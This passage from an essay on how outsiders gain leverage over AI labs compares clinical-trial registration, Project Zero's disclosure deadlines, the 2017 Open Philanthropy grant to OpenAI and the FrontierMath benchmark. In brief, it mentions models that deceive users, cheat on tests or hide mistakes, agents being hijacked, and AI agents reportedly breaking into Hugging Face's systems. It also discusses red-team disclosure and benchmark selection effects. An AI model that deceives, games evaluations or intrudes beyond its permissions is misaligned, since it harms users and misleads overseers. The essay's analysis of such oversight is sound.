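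Of the 147 adequately registered trials, 46 had published outcomes that differed from the registered ones. The change favoured a statistically significant result in 19 of the 23 trials where Mathieu and colleagues could judge its effect. Registration had made such changes detectable, but editors had evidently not compared the papers with the register before publishing them.

Two more recent audits looked at trials published in 2024. In *Prevalence of Prospective Registration and Primary Outcome Discrepancies*, Cristea, Naudet and colleagues randomly sampled 130 trials from across medicine. In *Impact of ICMJE Trial Registration Policy at 20 Years*, Nelson, Tse and colleagues checked 434 articles and found that 82.7% gave a registration number. They then studied 100 of the registered trials in more detail.

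| Audit | Trials examined | Registered in time | Mismatched primary outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathieu and colleagues | 323, indexed in 2008 | 45.5%, before the trial ended and with a clear outcome | 31% of the trials registered in time |
| Cristea and colleagues | 130, published in 2024 | 53%, no later than 30 days after the start | 35% of the trials registered in time |
| Nelson and colleagues | 100, published in 2024 with a registration number | 77%, before the start | 18.5% of all the outcomes compared |

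The last audit's results look better partly because it left out trials with no registration number. In the random sample, only 37 of the 130 trials (28%) were both registered in time and free of substantial changes to the primary outcome. Even so, registration has become much more common. An earlier study estimated that 21% of trials published between 2005 and 2017 were registered in time.

Drug companies, whose secrecy prompted the rule, may now comply with it better than academics do. *Towards full clinical trial registration and results publication* covers 473 trials that a Swiss ethics committee approved between 2016 and 2020. Because the paper starts from approvals, it includes unpublished trials and so gives the total that was missing in 2005. Companies registered 86.3% of their trials before the first patient enrolled, while researchers without a company sponsor registered 62.3% of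 theirs.

Much of the remaining problem is that authors can publish elsewhere. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) followed 176 trials submitted between 2019 and 2021 that had been registered late, in an unacceptable register or not at all. *The BMJ* accepted one of them, because its organisers had tried to register in time but had entered a wrong email address. Other journals published 154 more. Of the 155 published trials, 96 appeared in journals that claimed to follow the ICMJE's rules, and only 24 openly acknowledged the problem with their registration.

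For most of these authors, the penalty was a delay and missing out on publication in one prestigious journal. The median time from submission to publication was 12 months, but any rejected paper would have needed part of that time to find another journal. The ICMJE has no system for checking whether journals enforce the rule. In April 2025 it stopped publishing its list of journals that claimed to follow its recommendations, because of doubts about the list's accuracy. A journal that ignores the rule gains papers that stricter journals have turned away, so each journal has some reason to leave enforcement to the others.

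The rule also did nothing to make companies publish the results of the trials they registered, because a journal can't punish someone who doesn't want to publish in it. A 2007 American law therefore requires the organisers of many trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of completion. According to Clinical Leader (2026), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 29.6% of eligible studies had posted no results, although the agency can impose fines of up to $10,000 a day. On 30 March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, asking them to comply voluntarily (FDA, 2026). Citeline, a drug-industry information service, notes that some of the reminders seem to have gone to organisers with valid reasons for delay.

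### The data-sharing proposal of 2016

In January 2016 the same committee, by then with more member journals, proposed a much larger requirement. The ICMJE's *Sharing Clinical Trial Data* (2016) proposed that authors be required to share the anonymised records of individual patients behind their results within six months of publication. Other researchers could then check the analysis or use the data to study new questions.

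The committee invited comments and received 319, mostly from people who run trials. TCTMD's *ICMJE Gets an Earful on Its Data-Sharing Proposal for Clinical Trials* describes objections about privacy, the cost of preparing the data, and rivals who would profit from work they had not done. One commenter threatened never to publish in the member journals if the policy took effect. Others wanted the editors to go further. Members of a Yale University project that gives researchers access to trial data suggested a three-year ban from the member journals for authors who failed to share their data.

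The most organised opposition came from Devereaux, Guyatt and colleagues (2016), whose *Toward Fairness in Data Sharing* was endorsed by 282 investigators in 33 countries. They argued that researchers spend years on a trial partly to write several papers from it, and that six months would not be long enough. They proposed giving the original team exclusive use of the data for two years after publication, plus six months for each year the trial had taken, up to five years. The team behind a four-year trial would therefore have the data to itself for four years.

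In June 2017 the editors settled for much less. *Data Sharing Statements for Clinical Trials* (Taichman, Sahni and colleagues, 2017) required authors only to state whether they would share patient data and, if so, how. Authors could answer "No", as in one of the paper's examples. The rule applied to papers submitted from July 2018, and trials that started enrolling from 2019 also had to include a sharing plan in their registration. The editors said they were still committed to making sharing normal and might consider authors' statements when choosing papers.

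They explained that the systems needed for universal data sharing did not yet exist, and acknowledged concerns about resources, risks to patients and researchers' interests. In 2004, by contrast, a suitable register was already open and free to use. Filling in its fields took far less work than preparing thousands of patient records for strangers, and researchers did not lose any future papers by doing it.

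The editors also depended on the people they were trying to pressure, because the academic researchers who opposed the proposal write and review many of the journals' papers. Clinton had a similar problem when American exporters campaigned against his threat to China. The editors gave opponents time to organise by publishing a draft, which the ICMJE had not done with earlier policies, although researchers would probably have objected to a finished rule as well.

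The sharing rule would have been harder to enforce than the registration rule, even for a determined committee. Authors must register a trial before a journal considers their paper, but they would have had up to six months after publication to share their data. By then the journal would have had nothing left to withhold. For authors who did not share, the editors proposed publishing an expression of concern, telling the authors' employers or funders, or retracting the paper. Retraction would have removed a possibly sound study from the medical literature because its authors had broken a promise to share data.

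### What labs need as much as drug companies needed journals

Drug companies wanted to publish in leading journals because doctors trusted those journals, and academic researchers needed to publish in them to advance their careers. Frontier labs do not depend on any journal in this way. They publish research on their own websites, and customers can judge much of a new model's quality by using it.

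Customers cannot easily judge whether a model is safe, so the closest equivalent to journal publication is probably a trusted outside verdict on safety. At present a lab can release a model without one. If governments, insurers or large business customers refused to deal with a lab that lacked an evaluator's approval, the evaluator could block something the lab wants. The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 are a step in this direction, but a lab that can choose its auditor may avoid the strictest, just as authors rejected by *The BMJ* found other journals. Evaluators have begun to publish common minimum terms, which could make this harder, though antitrust law may limit competing firms' ability to jointly refuse a customer.

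Benchmark scores are another possibility, since labs like to advertise good results on well-known tests. The organisers of a respected public ranking could refuse to list a score unless the lab had announced the test before running it and agreed to disclose every attempt. This would address the same kind of selective reporting that trial registration does. A lab could still publish its scores elsewhere, so the condition would matter only if customers and journalists gave much more weight to the ranking than to scores published outside it.

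Even without that much power, evaluators could adopt the most useful part of the journals' design by agreeing to test a model only if the lab publicly announced the evaluation before it began. The announcement would be a small burden on the lab, anyone could check that the lab had made it, and the lab would have to commit before knowing the findings. The lab might still keep parts of the report secret, but outsiders would know that the report existed and could ask to see it.

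## Security researchers who set deadlines for software companies

Security researchers get their leverage from threatening to publish, unlike medical editors, who got theirs from refusing to. A software company wants anyone who finds a flaw that attackers could use to keep quiet until a repair is ready. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the researcher reports the flaw privately and works out with the company when to tell the public. Many researchers now add a deadline, after which they publish whether or not the company has repaired the flaw.

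### From full disclosure to fixed deadlines

In the 1990s companies often ignored private reports of security flaws, since customers could not complain about flaws they had never heard of. Some researchers responded with full disclosure, posting every detail at once on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq. Companies objected that this armed attackers before anyone could defend against them. In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy".

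The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports of software flaws between researchers and companies, used to wait for a fix before publishing in most cases. In October 2000 it adopted a policy of publishing 45 days after the first report, with or without a fix (CERT/CC, 2000). It can still change the date, for example by publishing sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the repair requires changing a technical standard.

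Google formed Project Zero in 2014 to look for flaws in widely used software, most of it made by other companies. Google's researchers had previously let companies choose when a flaw would be made public. Project Zero (2019) recalls that after more than a decade of this, many fixes still took over six months and some never came. The team set a 90-day deadline for companies to fix a flaw before it was made public, and soon published unrepaired flaws in Microsoft and Apple products. In one dispute, a company's monthly update was due two days after the deadline. MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) describes the compromise that followed, which gave companies up to 14 more days if they had already scheduled a fix.

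Project Zero has changed its rules several times since then.

| From | When Project Zero publishes the technical details |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | 90 days after the report, even if the fix comes earlier |
| April 2021 | 30 days after a fix that meets the 90-day deadline, otherwise at the deadline |
| July 2025 | As in 2021, but the team also announces within about a week that it has reported a flaw |
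| November 2026 | 90 days after the report, whether or not there is a fix |
| February 2027 | 60 days after the report |
| January 2028 | 30 days after the report |

The 2020 rule gave companies a reason to release fixes early, because customers would then have longer to install them before the details came out. Willis (2021), writing for the team, admitted that the rule had not noticeably changed how fast companies produced fixes. Willis expected to cut the deadline to 84 days in 2022 and to keep lowering it, but it was still 90 days in 2026.

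The announcements introduced in 2025 name the company, the product and the deadline but leave out technical details. Willis (2025) explains that they are mainly for businesses further down the supply chain, such as phone makers that use another firm's chips and may not know a fix is coming. They also resemble a clinical trial register, because the public learns that a report exists before anyone knows the outcome.

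AI prompted the latest change. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and that attackers can work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately. Keeping the details secret for 30 days after a fix therefore protects hardly anyone. The team also no longer has time to negotiate each grace period. Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*, reports the dates of the two coming reductions.

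### Why the threat is easy to believe

A security researcher who publishes a flaw loses little and may gain a reputation, whereas an evaluator who walks away from a lab loses access and can no longer help make its models safer. The security researcher also sets the publication date in the first report and then only has to keep to it, so a company that wants more time has to ask for it.

In the bargaining model's terms, r, the replaceable share, is close to zero because the company can't get this researcher's silence from anyone else. The chance that Project Zero publishes after a refusal, p, is close to one, since it had extended its deadlines in only 10 of 2,103 cases by 2025. The longest extension, to 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of processors found in most of the world's computers. Assurance, q, was also high, because from 2021 a company that repaired a flaw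 on time could count on 30 more days of secrecy. With r at zero and p and q at one, the condition for compliance reduces to B > C, meaning that the company hurries whenever silence is worth more to it (B) than the cost of hurrying (C).

Researchers may also need a lower chance of success to justify setting a condition. In the earlier example, a condition that would gain 10 if it worked and lose 2 if it failed needed a one-in-six chance of success. If carrying out the threat loses only 0.2, a chance of about one in fifty is enough. But the loss is that small only if publishing an unfixed flaw does little harm to the software's users.

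Under its new rule, Project Zero no longer rewards companies with extra secrecy, but they still have a reason to hurry. The details come out on a known date, and a company that has not fixed the flaw by then will have to explain to its customers why they are exposed.

### Whether deadlines speed up repairs

By July 2025 Project Zero had reported 2,131 flaws under the 90-day deadline and had published 95 of them before users could get a fix. By its count, companies repaired 95.5% of all the flaws in time, and 96.9% of those reported since the grace period began in February 2015. Subtracting the later flaws from the totals gives about 83% for the months before. Almost all of the improvement comes from the grace period itself, because companies have repaired only 85% of the later flaws (1,629 of 1,927) within the original 90 days.

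These rates show that companies usually meet the deadline, but they are weak evidence of how fast companies would have been without one. Project Zero's best evidence on that question is the contrast with its researchers' earlier experience. Project Zero also says that one company responded 40% faster over a seven-year period and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

Schoen (2022) reports that the average time vendors took to fix a flaw the team had reported fell from 67 days in 2019 to 52 in 2021. Microsoft's average fell from 85 days to 76 and Apple's from 71 to 64, while Google's own rose from 49 to 53. About half of the overall fall came from a mixed group of smaller vendors and projects, whose average fell from 63 days to 29. Schoen cautions that the team may simply have been looking at different products by 2021.

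Companies may also handle Project Zero's reports faster than other people's because they know the team will publish. Project Zero acknowledges that some companies have put its reports ahead of reports without a deadline. This is good evidence that the threat to publish works, but some of the speed comes from delaying other researchers' reports.

The shorter deadlines will be much harder to meet. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed 57 reports from 2026 that companies had resolved by early November, taking 48 days on average. Only 36 took 60 days or less, and only 19 took 30 or less. Another six had passed the deadline without a fix, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

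In an economic model by Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), a software company tends to wait longer than is best for society before releasing a fix, because its customers bear part of the losses from an attack. A public body can correct for this by shortening the period of secrecy. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) estimated the effect of disclosure from a larger sample of real cases. They found that once a flaw became public, the chance that the company would release a fix on any given day rose almost two and a half times.

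That estimate is uncertain. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) re-analysed the 2010 paper's data on flaws from 2001 to 2003. Before adjustment, companies fixed privately reported flaws sooner than public ones, perhaps because researchers kept the most dangerous flaws private and companies dealt with those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, the blog concluded that privately reported flaws took about 35% longer to fix. But it seems to have misread its model, which estimates the rate at which fixes arrive, so a positive effect means faster fixes. Read that way, the adjusted result also shows private reports being fixed sooner. The model fits the data poorly and doesn't overturn the published estimate, but it shows how much the answer depends on separating the effect of publicity from the kinds of flaw that become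 public.

Both analyses compare publicly known flaws with flaws that are still private, but Project Zero gets most of its results before it publishes anything, so neither analysis quite tests a deadline. Drezner found the same pattern in economic sanctions, where the threat alone often won concessions.

### Whether publication helps attackers

One objection to deadlines is that publishing an unrepaired flaw gives criminals instructions while users have no defence. Temple University course notes summarise an econometric study which found that, after full disclosure, attacks began and declined sooner and reached more of the vulnerable systems, but their total volume did not change. The study is about full disclosure, so it probably overstates the harm of publishing after 90 days, when most companies have a fix.

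Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* that attacks also jumped when a company released a fix for a previously secret flaw. Keeping a flaw secret until the fix is released therefore delays part of the danger without removing it.

Project Zero replies that its deadline has almost no short-term effect on what attackers can do. It publishes few unrepaired flaws, and a fix usually follows soon after. Each flaw is typically one of several an attacker would need, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could probably have succeeded without the team's help. Attackers also regularly find the same flaws independently, so keeping a flaw secret may leave users exposed without their knowledge.

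AI has weakened part of this reply. If AI models can quickly turn a report into a working attack, the difficulty of exploiting a published flaw protects users less than it did. But AI also makes it more likely that someone else has already found the flaw, so keeping it secret is less useful. Silvanovich shortens the deadline for this second reason. A shorter deadline is reasonable if companies can also use AI to speed up their repairs, but risky for those that can't.

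Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. Anthropic has used its Claude models to search such projects for security flaws and reports that it had told maintainers about 5,087 flaws by 2 November 2026. It knew of fixes for 629 of these, or 12%, though many of the reports were recent. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens its deadlines from 90 days to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, starting in January 2027.

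Anthropic has not always kept to its deadlines. Soon after the company began publishing a record of its reports, the security firm VulnCheck noted that Anthropic had not disclosed ten findings that were past the 90-day limit, and that 168 more would reach it within a month. In November Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days to fix overdue serious flaws, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026). The leniency is understandable, but it shows a limit of setting deadlines. Project Zero can carry out its threat to publish because it rarely has to. Maintainers know that publishing thousands of unrepaired flaws in volunteers' software would do far more harm.

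### Reporting flaws in AI models

Researchers have already applied the 90-day convention to an AI lab. In August 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues told OpenAI that ChatGPT could be made to reveal parts of its training data, and they published the finding 90 days later.

Researchers who test AI models have less legal protection than those who test ordinary software, and even software researchers had to win theirs. In 2005, Cisco went to court to stop Michael Lynn from discussing a flaw in its routers. In 2022, the US Justice Department told prosecutors for the first time not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't clearly cover someone testing a chatbot for bias or dangerous advice, and it doesn't prevent a company from closing the tester's account.

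In 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that labs promise not to sue or suspend the accounts of people who tested models in good faith and followed rules for reporting what they found. Labs can't easily tell researchers from criminals by what they type, so the paper suggested letting universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers and giving people who lost their accounts a fair appeal. More than 100 researchers signed an open letter in support. That October, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption from copyright law for this kind of research. It reasoned that the obstacles came mainly from the companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not change.

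Longpre and colleagues followed this in 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposed a full reporting system for general-purpose AI. Researchers would use a standard form, so that a lab could reproduce a problem and judge its urgency. Labs would accept reports about many kinds of flaws, not only security holes, and would protect the people who sent them. A central body would pass each report to everyone affected, much as CERT/CC does, because a flaw in one lab's model often exists in others and in the products built on them.

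By late 2026, labs had adopted parts of this approach. OpenAI runs a programme that pays for reports of safety and abuse risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities, such as ways to hijack an AI agent acting for a user. Rewards go up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek, and OpenAI decides whether to pay.

The labs have not committed to a deadline after which researchers may publish the flaws they report. OpenAI says it will work out a publication date with the researcher once it has a fix or a sufficient mitigation. In a version of its policy on the reporting platform HackerOne, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to disclose even a flaw's existence until it gives written permission. Under both policies, a flaw stays secret if the lab does nothing. Anthropic does set deadlines for flaws in other people's software, which become public by default if the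 developer does nothing, but those deadlines generally don't apply to flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic.

### What makes AI flaws different

A programmer can often repair a software flaw by changing a few lines of code. A model's tendency to deceive users, or to give dangerous advice when someone phrases a request in a certain way, comes from its training, and perhaps nobody knows how to remove it. The lab can add a filter or train the model further, but similar requests may still cause the same behavior. If people have already downloaded the model, the lab can't recall their copies. A deadline is useful only if the company can act before it expires. Publishing a dangerous flaw that no one can repair could leave users permanently worse off.

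It is also harder to tell whether a lab has repaired a flaw. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of attempts, and the lab reduces this to 0.2%. A researcher who makes 100 new attempts has about an 82% chance of seeing no misbehaviour, and would need roughly 1,500 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A sensible deadline for such flaws would have to state how rare the behaviour must become and how the two sides will measure it.

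Publishing many of the findings that matter most to AI safety, though, is less dangerous than publishing software flaws. A report that a model cheats on tests or hides its mistakes gives criminals little to use, and it gives customers a reason to check the model's work. Researchers could publish such findings at once or after a short deadline, and keep longer deadlines for flaws that would help someone cause harm.

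Researchers need access to a lab's model to check the lab's repairs. They usually test it through an account on the lab's computers, whereas someone testing ordinary software usually has a copy that the company can't take away. A lab that dislikes a report can close the researcher's account, which wouldn't stop that report from being published but could prevent the next one. A safe harbour that protects researchers from lawsuits but not from losing their accounts therefore leaves the lab its most convenient way to retaliate.

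Evaluators with inside access are in an even weaker position. They may learn far more than someone using the public product, but they have usually signed a confidentiality agreement, and some contracts let the lab remove material from their reports. If they publish without permission, they could be sued and lose their access. They could instead negotiate a deadline before they start work, since the lab is unlikely to agree to one after they have found something embarrassing. The lab would have, say, 30 days to identify trade secrets or dangerous details in a report, and the evaluator could then publish the rest without further consent.

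## Money and data given to labs: the 2017 grant to OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Outsiders usually have the most bargaining power before they hand over money or data, just as they do with evaluations. Two organizations that cooperated with OpenAI had little power over what it did afterward. In 2017 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million and received a seat on its board. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI built a mathematics benchmark with OpenAI's money and let the company see most of the answers.

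### The terms of the 2017 grant

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. At the time of the 2017 grant, OpenAI was a nonprofit little more than a year old. It had asked Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed $10 million a year in general support for three years. Under the proposal, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director.

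Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that it expected to achieve more through its partnership with OpenAI than through the grant money. It thought that very powerful AI might arrive within 20 years and that OpenAI could then matter more than any group working only on risk. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week to argue for research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

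The same account disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers' views in identifying OpenAI and DeepMind as the most promising labs to work with, so some of its advice came from employees of the organisation it was about to fund. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the account before publication.

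The published terms required very little of OpenAI. They set no minimum amount of safety research, did not limit what OpenAI could build or release, and gave Open Philanthropy no say over changes to OpenAI's legal structure. Open Philanthropy planned informal yearly reviews and, after three years, a deeper review of whether OpenAI was reducing the risks from AI or moving in that direction with Karnofsky's help. The result would affect any renewal, but the published terms did not make the second and third payments depend on it.

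### What became of the board seat

| Date | Directors | Director linked to the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 | 4 | Karnofsky |
| About 2021 | 9 | Karnofsky |
| 17 November 2023 | 6 | Helen Toner, whom Karnofsky had endorsed |
| After the November 2023 crisis | 3 | None |

Karnofsky's vote counted most in early 2018, when OpenAI listed him as one of only four directors. In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company to attract investors, whose returns were limited to a fixed multiple of their investment (100 times for the first investors). The nonprofit's board still controlled the company, but OpenAI now had other sources of money. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, a hundred times Open Philanthropy's yearly payment.

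Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after the three-year grant had ended. Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to found Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, and he cited a potential conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy lost the seat because of a relationship it had disclosed at the start. Karnofsky endorsed Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, as his replacement.

On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors, including Toner, dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal power to dismiss him, but almost all of OpenAI's employees, many of whom were about to sell shares at a high price, threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had also voted against him, left the board. The people who stood to lose money were free to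 resist, like the American exporters who opposed Clinton's threat to China, and they could also take the company's main asset, its staff, with them.

In October 2025 OpenAI restructured again, removing the cap on investors' returns. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the company and can appoint its board. Open Philanthropy had no formal role, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California did, because they supervise charities. Before agreeing not to oppose the change, they obtained commitments that a safety committee of the nonprofit could halt the release of a model. They could threaten to block something OpenAI badly wanted, which Open Philanthropy could not do in 2019.

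Christiano, one of the advisers named in the 2017 disclosures, has since joined that committee. Christiano (2026) writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the decision is not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The appointment is weak evidence that the grant had a lasting effect, because Christiano is a prominent alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI.

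### Whether the grant did any good

Critics first objected to the endorsement implied by the grant. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, yet too small to matter much to OpenAI. On this view, OpenAI mainly gained approval from a funder known for worrying about AI risk. Hoffman probably underestimated how much the money mattered. OpenAI later put total donations to its nonprofit at about $130 million, which would make the grant almost a quarter of them. But the approval may have been worth more, because it could encourage people concerned about AI risk to take jobs at OpenAI. Those recruits did safety research, and some also helped OpenAI build more capable models faster.

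The other main criticism is that the money itself sped up AI development. It could have paid for experiments that produced the impressive results OpenAI needed to attract investors. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money from someone else, and might have created its for-profit company sooner. The critics then ask why OpenAI would give up a board seat if it could easily have found other funding. Defenders answer that young companies routinely offer seats to major backers and want good relations with them.

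The defence weakens the case that the grant gave Open Philanthropy leverage. If OpenAI could easily have replaced the $30 million, the grant did little to speed up AI, but threatening to withhold it would also have put little pressure on OpenAI. Open Philanthropy could still influence OpenAI by persuading the other directors, as it had said it hoped to do.

Karnofsky rejected the suggestion that the grant had done more harm than good in a January 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but argued that OpenAI had set some important precedents and probably cared more about AI risk than whatever company would have existed in its place. He also distinguished the effects of OpenAI from those of the grant, which was intended in large part to give the funder a role in early decisions.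 Karnofsky had been one of the people responsible for the grant, and the interview came ten months before the board crisis.

Few results can be traced to the grant with confidence. It clearly gave Karnofsky several years of access and a vote. According to one second-hand account, it also led to good changes inside OpenAI, but confidentiality agreements prevent the people involved from describing them, so outsiders can't assess them. Some defenders pointed to OpenAI's July 2023 promise to devote a fifth of the computing power it then had to alignment research, but Karnofsky had left two years earlier, and OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for that work in 2024.

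The grant's clearest later effect may be Toner's vote to dismiss Altman. Four of the six board members voted for dismissal, the minimum for a majority, so her vote was necessary. If Karnofsky's endorsement won Toner her seat, the grant indirectly helped cause both the dismissal and the directors' later defeat, which left the board with fewer people whose main concern was safety.

### What OpenAI could see of FrontierMath

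FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that were extremely difficult for AI models when Epoch AI released them. They range from doctoral-level exercises to questions close to current research. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the group approached several potential funders before OpenAI agreed to pay for 300 problems. The investor Nat Friedman had already paid for a pilot. OpenAI owns the problems. Epoch may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

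OpenAI could see both the problems and the solutions, except for a planned set of 50 problems whose solutions Epoch would keep to itself. This holdout set would let Epoch test whether a model could solve problems whose answers its developer had never seen.

Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI. It had already asked for permission to name OpenAI, but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, whereas earlier models had solved fewer than 2%. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's funding that day but did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them.

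Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that an AI company was paying. A contractor for Epoch complained about this in an online post, as Fortune (2025) reports, and Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised. In a reply to the post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Besiroglu said the contract had limited what Epoch could say, but that openness with contributors should have been "a non-negotiable part of our agreement". Epoch's later statement, however, says the contract had never prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. The contract therefore does not explain why many of them were not told, though it does explain why OpenAI was not named publicly.

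Besiroglu also revealed that OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the problems. That promise protected the benchmark's value to everyone else, but it was left out of the contract that restricted Epoch. OpenAI employees said the company had not trained on FrontierMath or used it to guide the development of o3. No evidence has emerged that they were wrong, but outsiders had no way to check.

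A promise not to train on the problems would also let a lab use them in other ways, such as choosing between versions of a model. Suppose a lab trains ten versions, tests them all on 250 problems and keeps the one with the highest score. If each version can really solve 25% of such problems, and their results vary independently, luck alone will raise the best score to about 29%, which overstates the model's ability.

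A holdout set is a better safeguard than a promise, but 50 problems are too few to detect the four-point advantage in the example. If a model's true success rate is 25%, its scores on the 250 visible problems and the 50 held-out problems would have to differ by about 13 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The holdout could still reveal that a model had memorised many of the answers.

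The holdout provided no check on o3's first score. Besiroglu's apology mentioned it as though it already existed, but Epoch later said it was still finalising it. Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 and measured about 10%. That version was a different model using less computing power, so the lower score does not show that OpenAI had misused the problems, but it does show that the public could conclude little from a score that only the benchmark's owner had measured.

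Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to make the same information public. The changes concerned disclosure, and OpenAI kept ownership of the original problems. OpenAI also commissioned harder problems, which gave Epoch another chance to negotiate.

### Better terms for money and data

Open Philanthropy paid in yearly instalments but published no conditions that OpenAI had to meet before each payment. It could have required, for example, that OpenAI spend an agreed share of its budget on safety research and report the figure. Even with such a condition, Open Philanthropy might have kept paying after a breach to avoid damaging the relationship, as the World Bank often did. The final payment would also have been a weak incentive once OpenAI could raise a billion dollars elsewhere. A funder in this position should ask for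 its most important terms at the start, when the lab needs the money most.

A benchmark developer could also supply problems in instalments, delivering each batch only if the lab had kept to the terms for the previous one. New problems are valuable because no model has seen them, so the developer keeps its leverage as long as it can write more. It would still have to detect any breach before delivering the next batch.

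A board seat gives a funder information and a chance to persuade, while a veto lets it stop a particular decision. In 2017 Open Philanthropy could have asked for the right to block any change that weakened the nonprofit's control. A contractual right would have remained in force after Karnofsky left the board, and a court could have enforced it without the support of OpenAI's staff. OpenAI might well have refused to grant that right for $30 million. The directors who dismissed OpenAI's chief executive in 2023 could not make the decision last, even though the power they used was broad and looks stronger on paper than a veto.

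Important promises should be in writing, mainly because this forces both sides to decide what they mean. A written version of the FrontierMath agreement could have specified whether OpenAI might use the problems to choose between versions of a model, or to write similar problems for training. It could also have set a penalty, such as losing access to later problems.

Someone outside the lab also needs to be able to check compliance. The lab's training records would be the most direct evidence, but an outsider would need unusually close access to inspect them. A supplier can more easily keep a larger holdout, or keep all the solutions and grade the answers itself. Even then, the lab may learn the questions when Epoch runs the lab's model on the lab's computers. In a 2025 call for research proposals, Open Philanthropy sought ways to run an outside test without revealing the questions to the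 lab or the model to the evaluator, but warned that this would need significant breakthroughs.

### Whether funders still have leverage

A $30 million grant would hardly matter to OpenAI today. The company raised $122 billion in March 2026, about 4,000 times the 2017 grant, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by 金融界's *消息称OpenAI完成110亿美元首期新融资 估值1.25万亿美元* (2026). A donor giving the same share of that round as Open Philanthropy gave of OpenAI's early donations would have needed about $28 billion. In November OpenAI received about $11 billion more at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to both that article and Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026).

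Large investors may still have some influence. OpenAI had hoped to raise at least $30 billion in the autumn but cut its target to at most about $20 billion after AI shares fell. A major investor could ask for safety terms when money is scarce, though it would have to care about them enough to risk losing the deal. Philanthropic funders rarely have enough money to do the same.

The labs are also becoming a source of philanthropy. The OpenAI Foundation is now the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It has the right to appoint the company's board, which gives it more formal power than any outside donor could buy. But when the 2025 restructuring took effect, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so it can hardly serve as an outside check.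 Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund that it will own, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

Outside funders can do much more with the same money by supporting evaluators instead of labs. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Redwood was one of two organisations that OpenAI brought in to investigate after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The grant is only slightly larger than the one to OpenAI in 2017, but it sustains an organisation that can examine a lab without needing the lab's money. The 2025 call for proposals offered smaller grants, typically $200,000 to $5 million, for harder tests and better ways of giving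 evaluators access.

FrontierMath illustrates what such grants could achieve. If a philanthropic funder had paid for it, Epoch could have owned the problems, named its sponsor from the beginning and kept every solution secret. OpenAI would then have had to accept Epoch's terms to get an independent score. It might have commissioned a private test from someone else, but that would have impressed the public less.

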